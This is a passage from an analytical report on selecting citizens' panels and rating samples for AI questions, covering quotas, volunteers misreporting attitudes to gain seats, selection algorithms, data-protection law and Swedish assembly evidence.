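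The pilots test different ways of including people. Lopes, who coordinates the project, says in *EU-CIEMBLY Project* that the Colchester pilot let affected communities help design the assembly, and that the Cypriot pilot used "intersectionality-informed recruitment". The Colchester pilot also relied on volunteers, whom the University of Essex invited to sign up in *Volunteers needed for Colchester housing discussion* (2026). Involving communities in the design doesn't by itself remove the resulting self-selection.

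The third pilot, planned for November 2026, is an "enclave", a separate assembly for people deeply affected by housing insecurity. It draws from a smaller population, so a small group can make up a larger share of it. If the people eligible for the enclave are 10% of the public and include everyone in a group that is 1% of the public, that group makes up 10% of those eligible. A random panel of 50 drawn from them would miss the group only about 0.5% of the time. A similar enclave on AI could bring together people harmed by automated decisions, but it couldn't claim to speak for everyone else.

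Organisers could instead add places for these groups to an ordinary panel. Roy and Greaves (2024) discuss an "additive model for sampling" in EU-CIEMBLY's *Theoretical models for an intersectional and inclusive citizens’ assembly*, but they list whether departing from conventional sampling is legitimate as an open question.

### When the pool is too thin

All of this assumes that the right people volunteer. A pool of 400 volunteers leaves at least 1,850 of the 2,250 cells empty before the draw begins.

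A pool can also have enough people to fill each quota separately but not all of them together. Suppose a panel of 40 needs 15 to 17 people aged 55 or over and 12 to 14 graduates. The pool has hundreds of volunteers, with plenty in each age and education group, but every older volunteer has a degree. No panel can meet both quotas, because it would need at least 15 older members, all of them graduates, and the limit for graduates is 14.

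If one older person without a degree joins the pool, the quotas become feasible, but every valid panel must include that person, alongside 14 older graduates and 25 younger people without degrees. Such a panel meets its quotas but has no younger graduates.

Volunteers who are certain to be chosen seem common. In at least half of the 47 lotteries that de Azevedo and Gölz compared, at least one volunteer had a practically 100% chance of selection, even when every valid panel was equally likely. They also note that deciding whether any valid panel exists is computationally hard in general, even with only three variables. An organiser can't always tell whether a set of quotas is impossible to meet by comparing each quota with the number of volunteers in that category.

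The organiser can then loosen some quotas, drop a variable or look for more volunteers. FIDE's *Including the underrepresented*, guidance from a European organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes how Climate Assembly UK recruited 80% of its members from randomly chosen households across the country and 20% from selected areas. The assembly also reserved extra seats for people from Northern Ireland. Extra invitations help most when the missing group lives in known places. They help less in finding people over 55 who have no degree and are excited about AI, because no address list identifies them.

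### Large rating samples and multilevel models

Even a rating sample of 1,500 people would leave at least 750 of the 2,250 cells empty. A 2% group would have about 30 raters, which gives a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

Multilevel models get more out of such data by letting similar groups inform each other. The model first predicts each cell's average rating from its separate characteristics, such as being a woman, being over 55 and having no degree. It then combines the prediction with the ratings from that cell. In a simple version, the estimate for cell $j$ is

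$$\hat{\theta}_j=\frac{n_j}{n_j+\lambda}\,\bar{y}_j+\frac{\lambda}{n_j+\lambda}\,m_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of raters in the cell, $\bar{y}_j$ is their average rating and $m_j$ is the prediction. The model estimates $\lambda$ from the data. It is large if individual ratings vary a lot, and small if cells often differ from their predictions.

Suppose the prediction for a cell is 60 out of 100, its five raters give an average of 80, and $\lambda$ is 20. The estimate is $\frac{5}{25}\times80+\frac{20}{25}\times60=64$. With 100 raters and the same average, it would be about 77, and with no raters it would be 60. Analysts can weight each cell's estimate by its share of the population to get a figure for the whole public, a technique called multilevel regression and poststratification.

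A model that estimates each small group's average partly from similar groups usually gives steadier results than treating each group alone, but it assumes that the groups are much alike. If a group's views differ because its members have had an experience that their separate characteristics don't predict, the estimate will miss most of the difference until many more of them take part. Intersectional arguments are about this kind of group. The weighting also requires every group's share of the population, and a census doesn't record anyone's party or view of AI. The model also doesn't correct for self-selection within a group.

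## Attributes that rest on what people say about themselves

Organisers can check a volunteer's age against a passport and an address against the invitation list, but they can't check whether someone is worried about AI. They can't check how someone voted either, because ballots are secret, although some US states record party registration. Quotas on politics, values and attitudes therefore depend on what volunteers write on a form, and their answers affect their chance of a seat. Some demographic answers are also hard to check, such as a volunteer's claim that she has no degree. The research below is about citizens' assemblies in general, and the AI examples are invented.

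### What a false answer is worth

Suppose 1,000 people volunteer for a 40-seat panel. A fifth of the public is sceptical about AI, so the organisers reserve eight seats for sceptics, but only ten volunteers are sceptics. Each sceptic has an 80% chance of selection. The other 990 volunteers compete for 32 seats, so each has a chance of about 3%. If one of the 990 falsely claims to be a sceptic, eleven people compete for the eight reserved seats, and that person's chance rises to 73%.

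An organised group can take most of the reserved seats.

| People falsely claiming to be sceptics | Seats they could expect if honest | Seats they can expect by lying | Real sceptics left on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 2.9 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

Lying stops improving a person's chance of selection only when about 190 people do it. The pool then has 200 declared sceptics, and everyone has the same 4% chance. This is exactly the fifth that the quota requires, even though 95% of the declared sceptics are lying.

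*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measures how skewed a pool is by dividing each group's share of the public by its share of the pool, then subtracting the smallest ratio from the largest. The invented pool scores about 19, which makes it somewhat more extreme than any of the paper's eight real pools, which scored between 3.2 and 15.3. The paper also points out that no selection program can entirely remove the incentive to misreport. If groups volunteer at different rates, a representative panel requires giving their members different chances of selection, which gives people a reason to claim they belong to a different group.

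### Does anyone do it?

There seems to be no published case of a named panel whose applicants misreported their characteristics. The closest evidence is in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024), which relays practitioners' anecdotes about people falsely claiming to belong to more marginalised groups, usually ones short of volunteers. This reportedly happens most with identities that are hard to verify, and people appear to act alone. The lack of named cases is weak evidence of honesty, because a successful lie about an opinion would leave no evidence.

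The best-documented abuse came from the organisers' side. Flanigan and colleagues' policy brief on random selection describes how an employee recruited seven members of the Irish Citizens' Assembly through personal connections in 2017 and 2018. Opponents of the assembly's recommendations then questioned whether it was biased. In the example above, 30 liars would get six seats, almost as many as the seven that led to those doubts.

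### How the selection program changes the gain

The formal model is deliberately pessimistic. A group of $c$ volunteers knows the quotas, the program and everyone else's answers, and can report anything at no cost. Let $\pi_i(w)$ be person $i$'s chance of selection when the pool reports answers $w$. If the group $C$ changes the reported answers from $w$ to $\tilde w$, its best-placed member gains

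$$\max_{i\in C}\,\bigl[\pi_i(\tilde w)-\pi_i(w)\bigr].$$

The researchers look for the group and the lies that make this as large as possible. They also measure how much a group can reduce an outsider's chance and how many seats it can move from one category to another.

In the example with ten sceptics, the choice of program makes no difference, since any program has to fill eight seats from the people who say they are sceptics. It matters once there are two questions. Suppose a panel of 40 must have 20 progressives and 20 conservatives, and also 20 sceptics and 20 enthusiasts. The pool contains:

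- 100 progressive sceptics
- 100 conservative enthusiasts
- 800 progressive enthusiasts
- no conservative sceptics

Each progressive enthusiast on the panel would have to be offset by a conservative sceptic. There are no conservative sceptics, so the 800 progressive enthusiasts have no chance of selection. Suppose one of the 800 claims to be a conservative sceptic. A valid panel can now include this person together with one of the other 799. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection first, and it can raise those 799 people above zero only by seating the liar, so it seats the liar in every draw. If ten people told the same lie, all ten would be certain of a seat, and only ten of the panel's 20 declared sceptics would be real.

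This example adapts a proof by Flanigan and colleagues, who conclude that a program is easy to exploit if it does not account for very high chances of selection. Minimax, an alternative, makes the highest chance in the pool as low as possible, but it does not account for low chances. In each of eight real pools, a closely related method gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

Baharav and Flanigan designed Goldilocks as a compromise. With $k$ seats and $n$ volunteers, the average chance is $k/n$, and the program minimises

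$$\frac{\max(\pi)}{k/n}+\frac{k/n}{\min(\pi)}.$$

The first term is large if anyone's chance is far above average, and the second is large if anyone's chance is far below average. The table applies four methods to the two-question example and then to a pool ten times as large, with the same mix and still only one liar.

| Method | Liar's chance, 1,000 volunteers | Liar's chance, 10,000 volunteers |
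|---|---|---|
| LEXIMIN | 100% | 100% |
| Every valid panel equally likely | 98% | 77% |
| Goldilocks | 100% | 36% |
| Minimax | 20% | 2% |

A larger pool doesn't reduce what a liar can gain under LEXIMIN, but it does under the other three, at very different speeds. The general results follow the same pattern. For Minimax, the most a liar can gain shrinks in proportion to $k/n$, provided the pool has enough people of the kinds needed to fill the panel, and no program can beat that rate. De Azevedo and Gölz prove that giving every valid panel the same chance also achieves the best possible rate, under equivalent assumptions. These rates only describe how fast the gain falls as pools grow. The gain can still be enormous in a pool of ordinary size, as the 98% in the table shows.

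Under Goldilocks, the gain from lying is at most of the order of $\sqrt{c}/n$ if every combination of answers in the pool is common, where $c$ is the number of liars and $n$ is the size of the pool. LEXIMIN can allow a gain of $c/n$. The difference matters if liars make up a constant share of the pool, say 1%, because $c/n$ then stays at 1% however many people volunteer, while $\sqrt{c}/n$ keeps falling.

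Goldilocks also did well on nine real pools. In seven, its lowest and highest chances of selection were both within 10% of the best possible. In the hardest case, its highest chance was 1.38 times the minimum achievable, compared with 3.5 times for LEXIMIN. But in four of the nine, the quotas forced every program to give somebody a 100% chance, so no program could have lowered the highest chance.

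Volunteers can lie effectively without understanding how the selection algorithm works. Flanigan and colleagues tested a simple strategy in which a volunteer answers every question with the option most underrepresented in the pool compared with the public. The strategy still worked against LEXIMIN even after they copied the real pools until there were at least 100 volunteers per seat.

They recommend larger pools, and think even doubling the usual size would help a lot with a suitable program. In the example with ten sceptics, a pool of 2,000 would contain 20 sceptics, and a lone liar's chance of a seat would fall from 73% to 38%. Doubling the pool would do less to stop an organised group, since 30 liars could still expect 4.8 of the eight seats. They also suggest dropping variables on which the pool is badly skewed. For an AI panel, that could mean deleting the quota on scepticism, which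 would remove the incentive to lie but also the protection for real sceptics.

### Four ways to make lying harder

Organisers could keep the quotas secret, but this works only if volunteers can't guess which groups are short of people. Guessing is easy for a panel on climate and may be harder for one on AI. Even a poor guess can greatly improve a volunteer's chance of selection. Suppose someone from a plentiful group misreports their group, with a one-in-three chance of picking the scarce one and otherwise picking another plentiful one. Their chance of selection rises from 3% to about 26%. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to check that the draw was fair.

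Asking the questions before announcing the subject is more promising. If the form asks about AI, housing, immigration and farming, an applicant doesn't know which answer matters. An invitation that doesn't mention AI also won't put off people who find it boring. However, some of those selected may leave when they learn the subject, and their replacements will know it from the start. The panel described in *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* recruited seven new members partway through to fill the gaps left by people who had dropped out. At that stage, applicants can tell from a recruiter's questions exactly who is wanted.

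Several questions are not much harder to fake than one if they all measure the same attitude. Someone posing as a sceptic can say that AI is dangerous, overrated and bad for children. Questions about past behaviour, such as whether the person has turned off an AI feature, require a more detailed lie, but the answers are just as hard to check. Organisers who ask several questions should combine the answers into one score, because separate quotas on each question would create more of the rare combinations that made the two-question trick possible.

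Wide quotas reduce the reward for lying. If the quota for sceptics is 4–12 instead of exactly eight, LEXIMIN will seat only four, because that leaves the most seats for everyone else. A lone liar's chance drops to 36%, but the panel now has half as many sceptics as it should. Looser quotas also aren't automatically safer against groups of liars. Baharav and Flanigan's upper bound on how many seats a group can shift includes the full width of the quota, here eight seats, because in the worst case false answers to other questions might push the number of sceptics from one end of the range to the other.

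Of the four, I'd choose the early questionnaire, with a larger pool if the budget allows. A determined group could still get around it by giving the same unusual answers on every subject.

### Honest answers that don't last

People can also give a wrong answer without lying. Someone who has never thought much about AI may tick "more concerned than excited" after reading a worrying headline and tick the opposite a month later.

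When a group is small, even a low error rate among everyone else can give most of its reserved seats to people who don't belong to it. In the example of ten sceptics and 990 others, if 2% of the others tick the sceptical answer on the day without holding a settled view, they add about 20 people to the group. The eight reserved seats are then filled from a group of 30, and settled sceptics get only 2.7 of them on average. An organised group of 20 liars would have the same effect. The same error rate among the real sceptics would remove only 0.2 of a person from the group on average.

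It is unclear how often people give such answers about AI. Flanigan and colleagues treat it as well known in their policy brief that polls pick up uninformed attitudes, and give this as a reason to hold a deliberating panel, but they don't estimate how often people's answers change. Unfamiliarity probably plays a part, since even among PRISM's participants, a tenth didn't know about language models. An organiser can measure the problem by asking part of the pool the same question again a few weeks later, before setting the quota.

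Here, several questions do help. If the answers to any two questions about the same attitude have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of the average of $m$ such questions is

$$\frac{mr}{1+(m-1)r}.$$

With $r=0.4$, one question has a reliability of 0.4 and the average of five has 0.77, where 1 would mean no random error. Averaging helps because careless mistakes go in different directions and partly cancel out. It doesn't correct for lying, because a liar's answers all go in the same direction.

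An answer can also change because the person's view has changed. If a volunteer reads about AI after getting the invitation and becomes a sceptic, her earlier and later answers were both true when she gave them. Organisers can limit this by asking close to the date of the draw, but by then applicants are more likely to know the subject.

### What data-protection law allows

In Europe, the law also limits some of these questions. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept a version of it after leaving. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* bars organisations from processing data that reveal someone's political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs unless an exception applies. Its list also includes ethnic origin, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not age, education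 or address.

A question about political party clearly counts as sensitive. A questionnaire on values may also count, if the answers reveal a philosophical belief. Questions about AI are harder to classify. "Do you enjoy using chatbots?" sounds like a question about consumer preference, while "Should the government ban facial recognition?" asks for a political opinion. A cautious organiser would treat both as sensitive, since the form will probably contain other sensitive questions.

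The usual exception is explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. Organisers therefore need to tell volunteers that their answers will be used to select the panel, even if the quotas are kept secret. A request to "help us with our research" probably wouldn't be enough. Consent to selection doesn't allow an AI company to reuse someone's political views for another purpose, such as personalising its products. Organisers who send out a questionnaire early can leave the final subject open, but they still have to explain why they are asking about politics.

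Besides consent, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists exceptions for substantial public interest, research and statistics, and data that people have manifestly made public. The last might let an organiser check a volunteer's claim against their public posts about AI, but it wouldn't cover private messages. Under the UK regulator's guidance, ICO's *Special category data*, an organisation that uses an exception also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds in Article 6, which apply to all personal data.

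Attitude quotas are still practical under these rules. Panels collect sensitive data when they balance on ethnicity or disability, and the British energy panel balanced on both, as well as on political views. The Scottish Government published a privacy notice covering special category data for its 2026–27 People's Panel, whose participants were recruited by the Sortition Foundation.

Organisers can't count people who refuse to state their politics towards a party quota. Excluding them removes the most private people from the pool. Organisers can instead add a "prefer not to say" category without a quota, but then they won't know the panel's true political balance. If six of 40 members choose that category, all six could support the same party.

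## Comparing real panels with the public, with and without quotas on prior attitudes

Attitude quotas rely on answers that nobody can check, and they make recruitment harder. They are worth using only if they make real panels more like the public. Researchers can test this by asking panel members, before they deliberate, the same questions as a national sample. If the members are typical, their answers should be close to the public's, even on questions that no quota covered.

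The most informative comparison comes from Sweden and concerns food and climate, so its lessons for AI are carried over from other subjects.

### Sweden's first two national panels

In 2023 the Swedish Food Agency asked about 60 people what would have to change for everyone to eat in a healthy, sustainable and affordable way. A year later the research programme Fairtrans asked another 60 how Sweden could cut its emissions, especially from transport. In *Who's in the Room?*, Daw compared both groups with national surveys. He also led the Fairtrans climate assembly, so he was partly assessing his own work.

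| | Food panel, 2023 | Climate assembly, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Volunteers | 132 | 490 |
| Fee per member | SEK 999 | SEK 8,000 |
| Variables for the draw | Age, gender, region, type of municipality, education | Demographics, geography, voting intention, worry about climate change |
| Questions on which members differed significantly from the public | 9 of 16 | 3 of 26 |

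The recruitment details for the food panel come from the agency's own report, *Medborgarpanel om hållbar livsmedelskonsumtion* (Blom and Quetel, 2024). The climate assembly's registration form included questions about volunteers' worries about climate change and which party they would vote for that day (*Climate Assembly in Sweden*, 2024). According to Fairtrans (2025), the assembly's 60 members almost exactly matched the country on all the chosen variables.

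Daw also gave each person a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers on which people differ most. The food panel's scores differed significantly from the public's, and its members were more worried about the climate and more supportive of government intervention. The climate assembly's scores did not differ significantly.

Self-selection could plausibly explain the three remaining differences in the climate assembly. Members were more supportive than the public of involving citizens in climate policy, felt more able to do something about the climate themselves, and were more likely to expect the green transition to create jobs. People who spend two weekends and several evenings advising on climate policy probably think citizens should be involved in it.

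But three differences out of 26 could also be chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a panel that didn't really differ from the public would show about one significant difference, and it would show three or more about 14% of the time if the questions were unrelated. Nine out of 16 is far too many to be likely by chance.

A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that the panel matched the public. If half the public agrees with a statement, a group of 60 has to differ by about 13 percentage points for the difference to be significant. The climate assembly could have been ten points off on several questions without any of those differences being significant. Daw's results appear in a conference abstract that doesn't give the size of the differences, and Fairtrans's publication list for 2021–2025 doesn't include a full paper on the comparison.

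### What else differed between the two panels

The quotas on party and climate worry may have reduced the differences from nine in 16 to three in 26, but the panels also had different subjects, and Daw asked their members different questions. Views on food policy may be harder to balance than views on climate, or the food questions may have been better at detecting an unusual group.

The food panel also paid less than the climate assembly. Its fee was SEK 999, and the invitation from Livsmedelsverket, the Swedish Food Agency, listed four sessions of about six hours each, which comes to roughly SEK 42 an hour. The climate assembly paid SEK 8,000 for 40 hours, or SEK 200 an hour. A higher fee can attract people who aren't interested enough in the subject to come otherwise, and panels of volunteers usually lack such people. Blom and Quetel suspect that the food panel's fee was too low.

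The fee probably also affected how much the quotas could shape each panel. The climate assembly had eight volunteers for every seat, so its organisers could choose among them. The food panel's organisers also started with a program that compared millions of possible panels and picked the one closest to national statistics. So many of the people it picked dropped out that the organisers held two more draws and eventually offered all 132 volunteers a place. The final panel was the 62 who still wanted to come, including four teenagers whom the organisers recruited through local schools.

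So the food panel isn't a good example of what demographic quotas achieve. The organisers tried to balance it in other ways, by sending extra invitations to people on low incomes and reminders to groups slow to respond, but the final draw selected almost nobody. The Swedish comparison is closer to comparing a small group of volunteers with a panel chosen from a large pool using many quotas.

The timing of the food panel's questionnaire is also a problem. The "before" survey was open from 27 March to 6 April 2023, and the invitation gave 1 April as the date of the first meeting, so members who answered late could already have heard the first experts. The organisers had also sent members a booklet about sustainable food to read beforehand. Some of the difference between members and the public may therefore come from what members learned rather than from attitudes they already held.

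Daw credits both the attitude quotas and the higher fee for the climate assembly's better match, but the data don't show how much each contributed. A researcher could cheaply isolate the effect of the quotas by drawing thousands of simulated panels from the 490 climate volunteers, using only the demographic quotas, and measuring how far the panels missed the national figures for worry and voting intention. The fee and subject would be the same for every simulated panel, so if adding the attitude quotas brought the panels closer to those figures, the improvement would be due to the quotas.

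The closest evidence on AI comes from Meta's 2023 Community Forum on chatbots, which had no attitude quotas. Its participants' views were close to the control group's in every country except Germany. However, this was a much easier test than Daw's comparison with the general public, because the control group had also volunteered.

### The strongest sceptics stayed away

The climate assembly matched the public well on average, but its members didn't cover the full range of scores in the national survey. Daw concludes that neither Swedish panel included the most extreme sceptics of climate policy.

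We'd expect some of this from any small group. A much larger national survey will nearly always include people with more extreme views than anyone on a panel of 60. If the strongest sceptics make up 2% of the public, a perfectly random panel of 60 would have none of them about 30% of the time. To show that sceptics were avoiding the assembly, a researcher would need to compare the panel with many random groups of 60 drawn from the survey, not just with the survey's full range.

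Self-selection is still a likely part of the explanation, because a quota can't control who volunteers within a category. Suppose the quota requires six people who say they aren't worried about climate change. Some unworried people haven't thought much about the subject, while others believe that climate policy is a fraud. Those who haven't thought much about it may be happy to spend a weekend discussing it for SEK 8,000. Those who believe it's a fraud may see the assembly as part of it and decline, so the first group could fill all six places.

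The food panel, which had no attitude quota, shows how few sceptics such a panel can include. Before the panel, 50 members rated the statement that humans have caused most of the current climate change on a scale from 1 to 7, and only one chose a number below the midpoint.

Climate Assembly UK had a quota on climate concern and a far larger pool, but it still had only four volunteers who were "not at all concerned", when a proportional panel needed six or seven.

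The quota was still valuable. A plain draw of 110 people from that pool would have included an average of 0.26 people who were not at all concerned, and three-quarters of such draws would have included none. With a quota, organisers can seat all four of the unconcerned people in the pool, which gets them most of the way to the target. If they publish both the target and the result, readers can see how many people are missing.

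An AI panel would probably have trouble recruiting different people. Those who think AI is a passing fad have little reason to spend several days on it, and those who refuse to use it may not want to help an AI company improve its products. A question about how concerned people are about AI could fail to identify both groups. Someone who thinks AI is useless may be no more worried about it than an enthusiast.

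### Which question to ask

Blom and Quetel judged the food panel fairly representative on its chosen criteria. They suggest adding country of birth, native language, minority status and disability to the criteria, but not any measure of opinion. Daw's results suggest that the panel most needed correcting on opinion.

Organisers who want an attitude quota have to decide which attitude to measure. This was unusually easy for the 2017 assembly on Brexit, because the country had just voted on the relevant question in a referendum. The organisers could ask volunteers how they had voted and knew the correct proportions exactly. No country has held a referendum on AI, so organisers of AI panels have to rely on surveys.

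Small changes in the wording of a question about attitudes can change how people are classified. According to one report from Københavns Kommune, the municipality of Copenhagen, the roughly 36 members of its climate assembly reflected the city's population in age, gender, education, income and attitude to the climate crisis. Another of the municipality's reports on the assembly describes the last variable as attitude to climate action. Someone who is frightened by climate change but thinks Danish policy can't affect it would count as concerned on the first measure and as a sceptic on the second.

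The Swedish food survey shows how large such gaps can be. Before the panel:

- 96% of respondents leaned towards agreeing that humans have caused most of the current climate change.
- 62% leaned towards agreeing that they often worried about climate change.
- 39% were positive about a tax on the most climate-damaging foods, such as red meat and cheese.

A quota on the first question would have been nearly useless for this group, because almost everyone gave the same kind of answer. It also wouldn't have balanced opinion on the tax, a policy the panel might recommend. The best quota question is one on which the public disagrees and whose answers predict disagreement about the panel's task.

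On AI, organisers could ask about trust, worry or support for slowing down development.

A question about trust has to specify what people are trusting. A user may trust a chatbot's recipes but not its medical advice, the company's privacy promises, or the government's ability to enforce those promises. "Do you trust AI?" combines all of these. A narrower question, such as whether a chatbot's health advice is usually reliable, would suit a panel on medical answers but not one on automated decisions about benefits.

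Worry is easier to ask about, and organisers can take a target from surveys that ask whether people are more concerned or excited about AI. But people worry for opposite reasons. One parent may worry that a chatbot will tell a teenager too much about drugs, and another that it will refuse to give information that could save the teenager's life. Both would count as concerned, but they'd vote against each other on a rule about refusals.

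Support for slowing down AI is closer to a policy choice, so it probably separates people more sharply on questions about regulation. It may be a weak predictor of how they want a chatbot to behave, since someone could want companies to build AI more slowly and also want today's chatbots to be less cautious.

For a panel on the pace of AI development, the question about slowing down is the obvious choice for a quota. For a panel on chatbot behaviour, organisers could reasonably set one quota on general concern and ask about trust, slowing down and a few specific chatbot rules in the questionnaire before the first meeting. If a national survey asks the same questions in the same month, organisers can see which views are missing from the panel while there is still time to invite more people.

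Several attitude quotas would be riskier with a small pool of volunteers. The climate assembly managed two, on worry and voting intention, with 490 volunteers, but the food panel's 132 might not have been enough. Combining the attitudes into one score avoids this problem, but organisers need a national survey that includes every question in the score, whereas a target for a single question may already exist.

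### Proportional or equal numbers for and against

Once organisers have chosen a question, they can seat each side in proportion to its share of the public or give both sides the same number of seats. The two methods gave almost the same panel for the Brexit assembly, but the choice matters much more when one side is clearly larger.

Suppose a panel of 40 will discuss whether to legalise assisted dying, which 70% of the public supports and 30% opposes. A proportional panel would have 28 supporters and 12 opponents, while an equal panel would have 20 of each.

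Equal numbers are appealing on a moral question because the strength of an argument doesn't depend on how many people already accept it. Outnumbered opponents may also speak less, but a seating plan is a simpler solution to that than changing the make-up of the panel. Twelve opponents are enough to put at least two at each of five tables. Organisers can do this with a proportional panel of 40 whenever the smaller side makes up at least 25% of the public, which gives it at least ten members.

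Equal numbers also make the final vote hard to interpret. Suppose deliberation persuades one in ten people on each side to switch. On average, the proportional panel would go from 70% support to 66%, and the equal panel would stay at 50%. A newspaper might then report that informed citizens were evenly divided on assisted dying, even though the even split came from how the organisers selected the panel.

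Organisers of an equal panel can fix this by reporting the votes separately for each side. If 18 of the 20 original supporters and two of the 20 original opponents end up in favour, the estimate for the public is

$$0.7\times\frac{18}{20}+0.3\times\frac{2}{20}=0.66.$$

This recovers the right answer if people would have been equally persuadable on a proportional panel. They might not have been, because an equal panel gives opponents more chances to speak. The method also requires a ballot that records each person's starting position, which members may not like.

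Giving each side equal seats gets harder to defend as one side gets smaller. An equal split between people who are concerned about climate change and people who aren't would have required Climate Assembly UK to find far more unconcerned volunteers, and it would have given a minority view as much weight as the majority's. Many questions also have more than two sides. A large group may be equally concerned and excited about AI, and a panel split equally between worriers and enthusiasts would leave them out.

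Equal numbers, like extra seats for small minorities, suit a panel that collects arguments better than one whose vote will be presented as the public's judgement. Proportional seats are therefore the better default for a panel that votes. Equal numbers are also reasonable when survey results differ so much that nobody knows the right proportions, for example when estimates of support for slowing down AI range from 40% to 60%.

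### Does an opinion quota settle the outcome?

A panel recruited without opinion quotas still starts with whatever opinions its volunteers bring. This weakens critics' objection that organisers who choose people for their opinions also choose the recommendations.

The food panel made 52 proposals, including 18 for economic measures such as taxes and subsidies and 13 for regulation. Blom and Quetel find it interesting that the panel recommended measures that would affect its own members' choices. But Daw found that the members already supported government intervention more than the public did. Without a more typical panel for comparison, we can't tell how much of the result came from deliberation and how much from who was on the panel.

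The organisers also influenced the outcome in other ways. They asked what society should do rather than what individuals should do, and gave members a list of problems to choose from, including that Swedes eat too many sweets and crisps. Blom and Quetel acknowledge that this list probably affected the recommendations, and an attitude quota would not have prevented that.

Panel members can change their minds, so opinion quotas don't necessarily settle the outcome. In the climate assembly, several people who were sceptical of certain measures changed their views, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Lessons learned from the Citizens' Assembly on Climate* (2024). Support for some measures clearly rose, and members became more convinced of the need to limit individual consumption, but they remained divided on whether economic growth helps the climate transition.

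Changes in a panel's average are weaker evidence, because different people may answer the first and second surveys. In the food panel, the share who were very positive about the tax on climate-damaging foods rose from 14% to 23%, but the change looks different when the percentages are converted into numbers of people.

| View of the tax | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 7 | 4 |
| Somewhat negative | 6 | 3 |
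| Neutral | 18 | 8 |
| Somewhat positive | 13 | 8 |
| Very positive | 7 | 7 |
| Total answers | 51 | 30 |

Seven people were very positive in each survey. The percentage rose because 21 fewer people answered the second survey. Some members may have changed their minds, but the same figures could have appeared if nobody had. Researchers need to compare each person's answers across the two surveys to know.

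Dropout can also undo a quota. In Daw's comparison, the climate assembly's members matched the public at the start, but only 49 of the 60 took part throughout. If the 11 who left were mostly sceptics, the group that voted was less balanced than the original one. Some majorities would have held even if all 11 had stayed and voted against them. For example, a specific increase in the aviation tax got 78% of the vote, or about 38 people, which would have been 63% of all 60. An AI panel with a narrow vote would need to report who left.

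Elstub and Escobar, in *The future of climate assemblies*, find emerging evidence that members of climate assemblies learn about the subject and discuss it about as well as members of assemblies on other topics. They add that this learning is only as good as the information members receive, which organisers can skew without meaning to. A panel could therefore start with balanced attitudes and still be led to a conclusion by one-sided expert witnesses. Organisers who set an attitude quota should choose witnesses with the same care.

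Another worry is that a quota on prior attitudes will divide members into fixed camps, because they may feel bound to keep the opinion they were chosen for. The Swedish climate assembly suggests this isn't inevitable, since its organisers used quotas on both party and climate worry and some sceptics still changed their views. But there was no similar assembly without those quotas, so we can't tell whether more people would have changed their views without them. The strongest sceptics, who might have been the most likely to form a camp, were also absent.

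Elstub and Escobar also mention Machin, who fears the reverse. She argues that climate assemblies try so hard to reach consensus that they suppress the conflict that serious climate action requires. If she is right, members who hold on to a minority view help the panel.

Knowing about a quota might make members more loyal to a camp. To test this, organisers could tell a random half of the members which attitude group they were counted in, then compare how often people in each half change their minds. With 20 people in each half, a single panel would be enough to detect only a large effect, but organisers could combine results from several panels that ran the same test.

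## How far demographics and stated values predict what people want from AI

In November and December 2024, the Sentience Institute asked two groups of American adults the same questions about AI. The questions came from its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which covers moral and social views of AI, particularly AI that might have feelings. One group was 1,099 people from Ipsos and similar survey panels, recruited to match the census on age, sex, region, race, education and income. The other was 1,510 people recruited through the "Representative Sample" option on Prolific, the platform that supplied PRISM's participants.

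The Prolific group matched the census closely on age and sex and roughly on race and region. Yet its answers differed significantly from the Ipsos group's on 82% of the items, even after the researchers weighted both groups to the census. For example, 66% of the Ipsos group supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 57% of the Prolific group. On a panel of 40, those shares would be about 26 and 23 supporters. The Prolific group also saw less risk in AI and showed less moral concern for it.

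An obvious explanation is that people on Prolific know AI better. 64% of them had had a conversation with a robot or AI, compared with 29% of the Ipsos group. If that explained the gap, organisers could close it with a quota on AI use. The researchers checked with a Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' averages into two parts:

$$\bar y_{\text{Ipsos}}-\bar y_{\text{Prolific}}=\sum_k b_k\,(\bar x_{k,\text{Ipsos}}-\bar x_{k,\text{Prolific}})+\text{unexplained}.$$

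Here $\bar x_k$ is a group's average on characteristic $k$, such as age or exposure to AI, and $b_k$ is how strongly that characteristic is associated with the answer. The sum is the part of the gap that differences in these characteristics between the groups explain.

The measured characteristics, which included age, sex, income, politics and experience of AI, explained very little of the difference between the Ipsos and Prolific groups. On a scale of how much mind people see in AI, the Ipsos group averaged 45.6 and the Prolific group 40.6. Based on these characteristics, the Prolific group should have scored about two points higher than the Ipsos group, but it scored five points lower. The characteristics explained 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI and 8% of the gap in caution about developing sentient AI. On the other three scales, they also predicted a gap in the opposite direction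 from the one observed.

This is a real case, in opinions about AI, of the hidden skew in the earlier invented examples. People on Prolific seem to differ from others of the same age, income and politics in ways that nobody measured, so quotas on those characteristics wouldn't fix the sample.

The Prolific group was far off target on education and income. Only 6% had an income of $100,000 or more, against 39% in the census, and about 11 people hadn't finished high school, too few for weighting to help much. Neither group was a random sample of the public, so the results show that the two sources disagree but not that Ipsos is right. With groups this large, a gap of four percentage points is statistically significant, so some of the 82% are small differences.

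### How much of a rating demographics explain

AIMS asked for general opinions, but many exercises on AI values ask people to rate particular replies. Researchers have measured how well a rater's characteristics predict these ratings, usually with $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that the characteristics account for. $R^2$ is also the share of variance that exact strata would remove in the earlier formula, so stratifying on a variable with an $R^2$ of 0.05 would lower a panel's typical error by about 2.5%.

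Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, found that the available information about raters explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the total variance ($R^2$) in ten sets of ratings. The data are now fairly old and mostly concern social-media posts rather than AI replies.

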